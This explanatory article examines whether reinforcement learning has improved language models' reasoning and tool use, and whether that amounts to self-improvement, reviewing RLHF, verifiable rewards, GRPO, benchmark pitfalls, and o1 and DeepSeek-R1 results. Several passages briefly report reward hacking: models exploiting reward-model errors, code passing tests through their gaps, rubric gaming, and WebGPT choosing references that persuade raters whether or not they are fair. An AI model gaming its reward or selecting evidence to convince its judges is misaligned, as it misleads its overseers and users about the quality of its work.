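# Has reinforcement learning improved AI reasoning and tool use, and is that self-improvement?

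## The claim and the training methods behind it

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train the model on a huge body of existing writing. Since about 2021, they have added reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces answers or actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make those that received higher rewards more probable. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer. Developers have reported large gains from RL, especially in mathematics, programming and the use of outside programs such as search engines.

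Many people infer from these gains that AI already improves itself, and companies' wording sometimes encourages this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes the model's "self-evolution" during RL. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter from July 2025, Meta's head Mark Zuckerberg wrote of "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* described this as improvement "without human input", a phrase that does not appear in the sentences it quotes from the letter. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (improvement that also makes a system better at producing the next improvement) spread on social media in 2026 after the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code. People now use the phrase both for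 a model writing software for its developer and for a model whose parameters change under RL, which are quite different processes.

The argument is that training has already made AI better at reasoning and tool use, so AI already improves itself. It depends on four premises.

1. Scores on tests of reasoning and tool use rose.
2. The training caused the rise.
3. The rise reflects a new ability.
4. The AI did the improving.

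Scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with what the training was meant to teach. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on RL for language models and found that most reported a much lower score for the starting model than its developer or standardized tests did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested correctly. A better prompt or a better way of extracting the answers would have produced much of the reported gains without any training.

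Training can also be the real cause of an improvement without adding a new ability. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of equation on one attempt in five before RL and four in five after it. The earlier model may have been able to reach each of those solutions with a few more attempts. Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model can also gain a new ability from other people's work. If linguists write ten thousand worked translations from a language new to the model, and the model learns to translate the language from them, the ability is new but the linguists supplied it. An AI researcher named Yang, who was about to join OpenAI, told Der Spiegel (2026) that algorithmic self-improvement still depends on humans, because they decide which part of the code the AI should improve and because AI is not yet good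 enough at evaluating its own results.

Whether "the AI did the improving" therefore depends a good deal on who supplied the examples and who supplied the reward, which varies with the type of training.

### Learning from examples: pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model processes existing text, and each adjustment raises the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the model's probability for a whole sequence $s$ as a product over its tokens,

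$$p_\theta(s) = \prod_t p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $s_{<t}$ for everything before token $t$. Training lowers the average of $-\log p_\theta(s)$ over the collected text. The result, before any further training, is a base model.

People wrote most of the training text, and developers choose what to include, which can take a lot of work. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, wanted a model that was good at mathematics. They trained a small classifier on 500,000 pages from an existing mathematical collection and ran it over a public archive of the web. They then hand-labeled more web addresses that had mathematical content and used these to retrain the classifier. After four rounds, they had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens.

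Everything after pretraining is post-training. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with example answers. The arithmetic is almost the same as in pretraining, with each adjustment raising the probability of the tokens in the example answer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as imitation of an expert, with the usual weakness that errors can compound. The examples show how an expert continues from an expert's position, so they don't cover the situation the model is in once it has made a mistake.

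In the standard case, human experts write the answers, but other models increasingly do, which is called distillation. One widely used dataset pairs each of about 46,000 mathematics problems with a solution generated by DeepSeek-R1, and excludes solutions with wrong final answers. A model that improves by training on such data does so with the help of a different AI.

### Learning from rewards: people and verifiers

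It is often much easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. Liu and colleagues describe a standard procedure that starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written answers. The fine-tuned model then generates several answers to each of many prompts, and people compare them. One example in the survey is a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The human rater preferred the second answer.

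From many such comparisons developers train a reward model, a second model that assigns each answer a number $r$ and so predicts which answer people would prefer. The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_w) - r(y_l))}}$$

The formula gives 50 percent when the rewards are equal, about 73 percent when they differ by 1, and about 88 percent when they differ by 2. Adding ten points to every reward would not change these percentages. The reward model can then score any number of answers that no person has seen, and RL adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores. RL also applies a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its state after SFT. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a language model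 under strong pressure to score well may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's errors. In RLHF, people therefore supply the example answers and the judgments behind the reward, which they make by comparing answers from the language model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a check of whether the answer is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on openly published training methods, introduced the name. A correct answer earns a fixed reward, and any other answer earns zero. The program or model that does the checking is called the verifier. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), verifiers can check mathematical answers by symbolic comparison, computer code by running unit tests (small programs that test whether the code does what it should), formal proofs with proof checkers,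 answers to factual questions by database lookup, and games by who won.

According to the same guide, the key advantage of RLVR is that the reward doesn't depend on a flawed reward model. The only remaining failure it lists is an answer that passes the check without being right, such as code that exploits gaps in the tests. That list is probably incomplete, because a verifier can also reject a correct answer whose format it cannot parse. A model can also reach the right number through bad reasoning, which a check of the final answer will not detect.

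RLVR doesn't require anyone to read the answers, which makes it practical to run on a very large scale. People still collect the questions and reference answers, write most of the tests and decide what counts as correct. The model produces the rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, from the prompt to the final answer, including any calls to outside programs. The "self" in "self-improvement" is partly justified because in RL the model trains on text it generated, and the reward determines which of that text is reinforced, whereas in SFT it trains on text from elsewhere.

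### What the tests measure

"Reasoning" has no agreed definition in this research. In practice, researchers measure it as the share of correct final answers on problems that take several steps. Common problem sets are GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems; MATH, which has problems from school competitions; and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder competition with 30 problems a year. Researchers also use programming contests and graduate-level science questions. The model usually writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before answering, but the score generally depends only on the final answer.

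In tool use, a model calls outside programs and uses what they return. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's outputs into text, which changes nothing outside the conversation, and actions, which fetch information or alter something. If the model calls for a search for "Einstein", for example, the software around it recognizes the call, runs the search and adds the results to the text from which the model continues. Developers may base the reward for tool use on the finished task, or they may add smaller rewards for steps along the way.

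Researchers measure tool use by a model's success on tasks where it has tools available. This score reflects both the model's skill and the tool's power, since a code interpreter does not make arithmetic errors. Running the same test with and without tools helps separate the two. Shao and colleagues list GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at 52.9 percent on MATH without tools and 69.7 percent with a code interpreter. Their own fine-tuned model scored 46.8 percent without tools and 57.4 percent with them.

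The two scores can also move separately. In another experiment, the same researchers gave a small model 400 billion tokens of additional pretraining on computer code. Its score on MATH rose only from 3.0 to 3.6 percent without tools, but from 2.3 to 10.0 percent when it could write and run Python. They then trained it on mathematical text, and the score without tools rose to 15.3 percent while the score with Python slipped to 9.4 percent. The model was weak and none of this training was RL, but the results are a good reason not to treat a gain in reasoning as a gain in tool use, or the reverse.

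### How one algorithm turns scores into learning

Rewards alone do not determine how a model should change. A correct answer is more informative when the model nearly always gets the question wrong than when it nearly always gets it right. An RL algorithm therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the model usually does on the question. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, gets the baseline from an additional model, typically about as large as the one in training, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Shao and colleagues replaced the additional model with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), was later used to train DeepSeek-R1 and many other reasoning models.

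For each question the model generates a group of answers, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The original work took its rewards from a reward model, but with a verifier they are simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then computes for each answer an advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

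$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. A correct answer is 0.75 above the mean and a wrong one is 0.25 below it. The squared deviations add up to 2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625 = 1.5. Dividing by eight, as in the *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) version of the formula, gives a variance of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by seven, as statisticians often do for samples, gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The advantages of the two correct answers add up to the same amount as those of the six wrong ones, with the opposite sign.

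The algorithm then assigns every token of an answer that answer's advantage and adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens from the correct answers become more probable in their context and tokens from the wrong answers less probable. The adjustment is about three times as strong for each correct answer as for each wrong one. Two mechanisms keep the update small. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the direction the advantage favors, moving it further no longer improves the objective, and a penalty again discourages drift away from a reference version of the model. The updated model then generates answers to new questions, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of steps.

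The formula does not take the content of the reasoning into account. If a correct answer contains a false step that the model later retracted, that step gets +1.73 like the rest of the answer. The method works because, over many samples, habits that appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones are reinforced overall. Checking one's work is plausibly one of those habits.

The advantages depend heavily on how many answers in the group are correct:

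| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the statisticians' survey, points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions the model answers correctly on almost every attempt or almost none. For example, a single success in eight attempts counts for far more than each success when there are four.

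If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are 0 too. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as in the definitions in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Every advantage is then zero, so the question contributes nothing to the update except the general pull towards the reference model, and the computer time spent on the eight answers is wasted. The same happens when all eight are correct.

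GRPO with a verifier can thus learn only from questions that the current model sometimes gets right. If the model solves a question with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^G$. If the model solves a question once in a hundred attempts, this chance is about 8 percent with eight answers and 47 percent with 64, the number Shao and colleagues used per question. If it solves a question once in a thousand attempts, the chance is only about 6 percent even with 64 answers.

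RL therefore depends on what the model learned in earlier training. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with little mathematics in its pretraining. After SFT on worked solutions, the model began RL with about 60 percent of the possible training reward. With methods that mixed imitation and RL from the start, the reward began near zero and rose slowly.

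RL may still be able to take a model beyond what it could already do. Training on easier questions may bring a question that is hopeless today within reach, and that question then provides a training signal. The arithmetic implies only that each step starts from a success the model has already produced.

### What a sound comparison needs

To show that RL raised a score, researchers need two models that differ only in that training. Both must start from the same model, take the same test and have the same inference budget. The inference budget is the computation a model may use to answer: how many tokens it may write, how many attempts it gets and which tools it may call.

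In the DeepSeekMath project, the gain attributed to RL depends on which model is the baseline. The project began with a coding model that scored 12.5 percent on MATH. Pretraining on mathematical text raised the score to 36.2 percent, SFT to 46.8 percent and RL with GRPO to 51.7 percent. RL therefore added 4.9 points. Comparing the finished model with the coding model would give a gain of 39 points, but most of that came from the earlier stages. The 4.9-point figure isolates the effect of RL fairly well, because the RL questions came from the SFT data, so new questions cannot explain the gain.

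Using more compute at inference can raise a model's score more than RL training does. When Shao and colleagues had the RL-trained model answer each MATH question 64 times and took the most common answer, it scored 60.9 percent, up from 51.7 percent with a single answer. That gain is nearly twice the gain from RL. Comparing the trained model's 64-answer vote with a single attempt by the model before RL would make both gains look like the result of training.

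The same model can get different scores on the same test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in a model's choice of tokens. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and scores on the small tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved them by up to 8. The researchers recommend at least ten seeds on small tests, a token limit high enough that no answer is cut off, the prompt format each model expects, and the same software setup for all models.

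Comparing an RL-trained model with its starting model shows whether RL helped at all. Showing whether RL helped more than imitation would have requires a second model, properly trained with SFT on the same problems. Limozin and colleagues found that a group of papers had compared their new mixtures of SFT and RL with SFT models weakened by two bugs in widely used training software. The more serious bug silently discarded most of the data in each update. Fixing both bugs raised the SFT model's average score over six tests from 48.3 to 54.0. With the same base model, data and tests, ordinary SFT followed by ordinary RL then beat all the new methods the researchers examined on mathematics.

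When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under standardized conditions, RL that started from a base model still produced clear gains, though usually smaller ones than the base model's own developers had got from instruction tuning. Most of the gains that other teams had reported for RL on small models already distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were too small to distinguish from chance.

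## What human feedback has improved

The oldest evidence for the claim comes from RLHF, which bases its reward on people's judgments. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published the founding studies between 2021 and 2023, using models now obsolete. The studies still matter because two of them compared RL with a less resource-intensive way of using the same kind of feedback.

### Operating a web browser

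In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. At each step, the model received a written summary that included the question and part of the current page, and had to reply with a command to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or quote a passage. The software saved the quoted passages as references, which the model used to write its answer when the browsing ended.

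GPT-3 could not use the browser after pretraining alone, because it had not learned the format of the commands. People therefore answered questions with the browser, and the researchers used about 6,000 of these demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People also compared about 21,500 pairs of model answers, and the researchers used roughly 16,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model.

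The researchers used the reward model for RL with PPO. They also tried a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the model's parameters. The model answered each question 4, 16 or 64 times, browsing from scratch each time, and the software kept the answer with the highest reward score.

Human judges preferred the RL model's answers to the SFT model's 58 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. With best-of-64 sampling and no RL, the figure was 68 percent. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over sampling alone, so the models in the main evaluation used human feedback but no RL. Judges preferred the best of those models' answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time.

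Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why sampling worked better than RL. The web is unpredictable, so it helps to visit many sites before choosing an answer. RL also makes a model's answers less varied, and it may exploit the reward model's errors more than sampling does.

Even the 58 percent is hard to read as a gain in tool use. After each browsing episode, the RL training added 15 episodes in which the model only wrote answers from references it had already found, so much of the practice was in writing. The judges also rated the finished answer. The gain is modest too. Careful tuning of the SFT model closed much of the gap the researchers first saw between it and the RL model. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the model's reward score by about 0.13 points, on a scale where a one-point difference means a 73 percent preference. A 58 percent preference corresponds to 0.32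 points, so the gain from RL was very roughly equal to that from two and a half doublings of the demonstrations.

Later work on tool use relied less on human comparisons. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first prompted models to use tools without training them to do so, then used SFT on recorded tool calls from people or stronger models. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used RL with feedback from the environment, such as whether a search led to the right answer.

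### Following instructions

A few months after *WebGPT*, which dealt with a single tool, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to the general requests that customers sent to GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors. The SFT data consisted of about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine model answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. RL then used 31,000 prompts without human labels, since the reward model scored the answers.

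The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, at 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 at 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The comparisons with GPT-3 mix the effects of SFT and RL. The best guide to RL's own contribution is that the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model about 73 percent of the time.

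Raters' preference for the small model does not show that training made it cleverer than a model more than a hundred times its size. GPT-3 was a base model, and a base model may respond to a request by continuing it with more requests of the same kind. Raters will prefer almost any sensible attempt at the task to that, even if neither model has solved anything difficult. Most of the tasks also had no correct answer. Generating text, such as stories, made up 46 percent of the prompts and brainstorming another 11 percent, while question answering and classification together made up about 18 percent.

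Preference would be a poor measure of reasoning even on mathematics problems. A rater who cannot solve the problem has little to go on except presentation, and may prefer a neat, well-explained wrong solution to a terse correct one. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, and a reward model trained on such choices can also learn irrelevant patterns. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists answer length, formatting quirks and raters' biases among the things that preference-based reward models tend to learn.

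RL lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks with known answers, including DROP, a reading test whose questions require operations such as counting and addition. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RL updates. However, on tasks that called for using only a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Users would notice this gain in reliability, but it is not the same as solving harder problems.

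### Exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) offers a more direct test. The company gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4's base model and to the model after RLHF. The average score was 73.7 percent before and 74.0 percent after. Thirteen scores rose and fifteen fell, some of them by a lot:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
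| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 28 exams | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of these score changes probably mean little. The gain on AMC 12, for example, is three extra problems. The average across the six mathematics exams (SAT, GRE, calculus, statistics and the two AMC contests) was 53.9 percent before and 55.0 percent after, so losses in other subjects aren't offsetting a large gain in mathematical reasoning. OpenAI had already worked on mathematics earlier in the training by mixing problems from the MATH and GSM8K training sets into the model's data.

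The test format helped the base model because each prompt included similar questions with worked explanations, which showed the model what sort of text to produce. This removes much of the advantage that RLHF gives in ordinary use, which is why OpenAI did not make the same comparison on free-response questions. The result therefore shows what the model can do with a suitable prompt. That is the right comparison for a claim about reasoning, but it understates how much RLHF helps make a model usable.

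Results on other measurements were mixed. After RLHF, GPT-4 did much better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. But its calibration got worse. The base model's confidence in an answer roughly matched its chance of being right, and this was no longer true after post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that the base model scored 3 to 5 percent higher than the released model on medical tests.

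However, comparing a base model with a released one does not isolate the effect of RLHF. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, makes this point about Meta's models, whose post-training also includes instruction tuning, safety filtering and answer formatting. The same problem affects the GPT-4 figures to some extent, because OpenAI also added SFT data during post-training. A small benefit from RLHF could have cancelled a small loss from safety training.

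Post-training can raise test scores, even though RLHF barely changed GPT-4's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of an open model whose average on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers updated only the post-training. The GPT-4 result reflects RLHF as it was practiced in 2023, before developers began to use RLVR on a large scale.

### Grading each step of the reasoning

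If raters judge whole answers by their general appeal, one remedy is to have them check the reasoning line by line. Researchers call this process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which uses only the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, compared the two on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

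Human annotators read solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. The researchers turned 1,560 graded solutions into 9,856 labels, one per step, and trained a reward model on them. They trained a second reward model only on whether the final answers were correct.

RL here meant repeated rounds of selecting solutions the model had written and training it to imitate them. In the version with human grades, the model wrote 96 candidates for each step, and the software kept the one with the highest score before the model continued. In the other version, the software chose among 96 complete solutions. At test time, every model also wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a vote or a reward model selected one.

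The researchers measured the share of wrong final answers and, among solutions with a right final answer, the share that contained a wrong step:

| Training | Selection among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| SFT | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT | Reward model trained on human step grades | 14.1% | 3.5% |
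| SFT, then RL | Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then RL | Reward model trained on human step grades | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Selecting solutions with a reward model trained on the human step grades cut wrong final answers from 22.3 to 14.1 percent. Also using that reward model for RL cut them by a further 1.2 percentage points. This is among the most direct measurements of RLHF's effect on reasoning in the early literature, and the effect is small. The share of solutions with a wrong step was 3.5 percent without RL and 3.8 percent with it, but the estimates are too noisy to tell these apart.

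Human grades also had no clear advantage over final answers for training the reward model. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the reward model trained only on final answers agreed more closely with the human step grades than with its own training labels. Perhaps noticing mistakes is the easiest way to predict whether a solution will end correctly. The comparison is a little unfair to the human grades, because there were few of them and the reward model trained on them started from the parameters of the one trained on final answers.

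Feedback on the reasoning mattered more when the model had no human-written solutions to imitate. After RL that rewarded only correct final answers, 19.8 percent of that model's solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step.

Six months later, OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They mostly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because labels on those would improve the model most.

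The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the whole solution. A ten-step solution with a 95 percent chance at every step scores $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so a long solution scores high only if every step is very likely to be correct. From up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the reward model picked a correct one for 78.2 percent of a sample of 500 MATH problems.

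The researchers also used 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to have been in the model's pretraining data. Choosing among 100 solutions with the step-trained reward model gave 72.9 percent correct answers, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions. In a smaller experiment that removed this difference, training on step labels still gave clearly better results, but the large reward model supplied the labels instead of people.

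These results are strong evidence that human grading can train a model to judge mathematical reasoning better. They do not show that it made the answering model reason better, and Lightman and colleagues state that they did not try to improve that model with RL. The reward model only picked from solutions the answering model had already written, sometimes finding a correct one on problems where only a few percent of the answering model's attempts succeeded.

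Human step labels have since become a minor source of training data. *MM-PRM* (2025) calls them costly and hard to scale. It describes the usual replacement, in which the model continues many times from a given step, and the step's grade is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers have extended step grading to agents in a similar way, because it is often unclear whether a single action was correct until the task is over.

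*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses OpenAI's labels in its experiments, which include RL. But a reward model needs to be more robust for RL than for selection. According to *VeriGate* (2026), models trained directly on step scores can exploit regularities in the scoring without reasoning any better, which makes such scores risky as the main reward. Its method ties the step scores to a verifier.

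### Written criteria for tasks without an answer key

Human judgment now often enters RL in the form of a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. In one version of the method of Gunjal and colleagues, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria met,

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

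where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have weight 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall has weight 0.9. Imagine a medical question with one criterion of each kind. An answer that misses only the optional one earns 2.6/2.9 = 0.90, and an answer that misses only the essential one earns 1.9/2.9 = 0.66.

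This stretches the definition of RLHF, because people may write the criteria but no person looks at the answers, and often a model writes the criteria too. Gunjal and colleagues measured how much it matters who writes them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and tested it on other questions from the collection. The model scored 34.8 percent after RL with the physicians' rubrics, 35.9 percent with model-written rubrics based on a reference answer, and 32.0 percent with model-written rubrics produced without one. After SFT on expert answers, it scored only 20.4 percent. The useful human contribution was apparently the knowledge in the reference answer, and it mattered little who turned that knowledge into criteria.

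The gains extended to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with checkable answers. There, RL with rubrics scored up to 7 percent higher in relative terms than RL in which a judge gave an overall mark without a rubric. This is some evidence of better reasoning, but models wrote the rubrics in this experiment.

The best figures for human-written rubrics come from Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data and so has an interest in the result. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, had experts write 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria, and tested every criterion on the judge model before using it. For example, they had to reword a ban on alliteration in a poem because the judge model counted "his heart" as alliteration. RL on this set raised the share of criteria that a 4-billion-parameter model met on new prompts by 15.5 points.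 It also raised the model's scores on two outside tests of instruction following by 8.4 and 10.1 points.

Training in a simulated company, again with expert rubrics, improved tool use in settings outside the training. Scores rose by 4.5 points on a test of function calling, by 7.4 points on simulated customer service and by 6.8 points on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks with many tools. This is much better evidence on tool use than *WebGPT* provided, because the tests measure completed calls and tasks instead of how appealing an answer is. However, the gains are measured against the model before training, so they don't show how much depended on human experts writing the criteria.

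Other work suggests that people write only slightly better rubrics than models do. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for agent tasks on a five-point scale. Model-written rubrics scored 0.2 to 0.4 points below expert-written ones, mainly because the expert-written ones covered unusual situations, such as a website that limits how many requests it accepts. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) trained agents with RL using only model-written rubrics, and found that this improved their performance on a tool-use test much more than SFT on a larger model's recorded attempts did.

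Rubrics also share the old weakness of reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that on tasks unlike the training tasks, the benefit of rubric rewards rises at first and then declines as training continues. The mix of criteria may matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found weaker effects with HealthBench's rubrics than with its own. In HealthBench's rubrics, 22.5 percent of the criteria concern things an answer should leave out, compared with 8.6 percent in the paper's own. When nearly every criterion rewards adding something, a model can raise its score by adding a bit of everything.

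### How far RLHF supports the claim

RLHF in the strict sense, with people rating a model's answers, clearly made models more useful and better at following instructions. It is weak evidence that RL has improved reasoning, because the gain was only about one percentage point on grade-school problems in the DeepMind study, and GPT-4's exam scores showed no clear change. For tool use, the evidence supports a modest gain on top of skills the model had copied from people. Evidence of large gains in either ability has to come from work using rubrics or, above all, RLVR.

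The case for calling RLHF self-improvement is weaker still. The model writes the answers it learns from, but the reward model learns to score them from human ratings, and developers need fresh ratings as the model's answers change. Improvement may also make the next round of training harder. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages a model to choose references that raters will find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly, and they expect the problem to grow as models become more capable.

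## Reinforcement learning and better reasoning

Most of the published evidence for large gains in reasoning comes from RLVR, which rewards correct answers. OpenAI gave the first prominent public demonstration on September 12, 2024, when it announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI probably used RLVR to train o1, but it never disclosed the reward.

### o1 and its two curves

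OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), contains two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a high school mathematics contest. One plots accuracy against the compute OpenAI used for RL, and the other against the compute o1 used to answer. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and in both graphs the points lie close to a straight line, so multiplying the compute by a given factor added roughly the same number of percentage points each time. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so readers can't tell how much compute was used.

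The training curve is the better evidence that RL raised the scores, because it follows a single training process. OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, its leading model without long reasoning, is more dramatic but harder to interpret. On the 2024 contest, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one answer each, while GPT-4o solved 12 percent according to the announcement's text and 9.3 percent according to its results table. OpenAI did not say which model o1 started from or which questions it trained on, so part of the gap may come from a better base model or better data.

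More computation at answering time raised o1's score further, to 83 percent with a majority vote over 64 answers and to 93 percent when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published much of what OpenAI had kept secret. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two models, and the simpler one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is the most important evidence that RL improves reasoning. DeepSeek started from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. It then applied RL without any SFT first, so the model's gain in reasoning cannot come from imitating example answers in post-training.

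The prompt template described, in a few sentences, a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant reasons through it before answering, with the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. The researchers left out any instruction to check the work or use a particular strategy because they wanted to see what RL would produce without one.

The reward had two parts. An accuracy reward depended on the final answer. For mathematics, a program compared the answer with a reference, and for code, a compiler ran the solution on test cases. A format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because, in its experience, large-scale RL trains the model to exploit the reward model's errors. It also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

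Training with GRPO ran for 10,400 steps and took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $202,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute at 3.75 percent of what DeepSeek used for pretraining.

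In the paper's first version, from January 2025, the average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training. The revised version, published in *Nature* later that year, gives the final score as 77.9 percent, a difference of 6.9 points, or about two problems on the 30-problem test. The difference most likely comes from the last part of the training run. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and both the scores and the length of the answers jumped.

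The full rise of 62 points is about 19 problems, far too many to be sampling noise. But 15.6 percent may not be a fair starting point, since a base model may do badly only because it isn't used to the format. A stricter comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that DeepSeek built from the same base with different post-training. It scored 39.2 percent, which still leaves a gap of almost 39 points.

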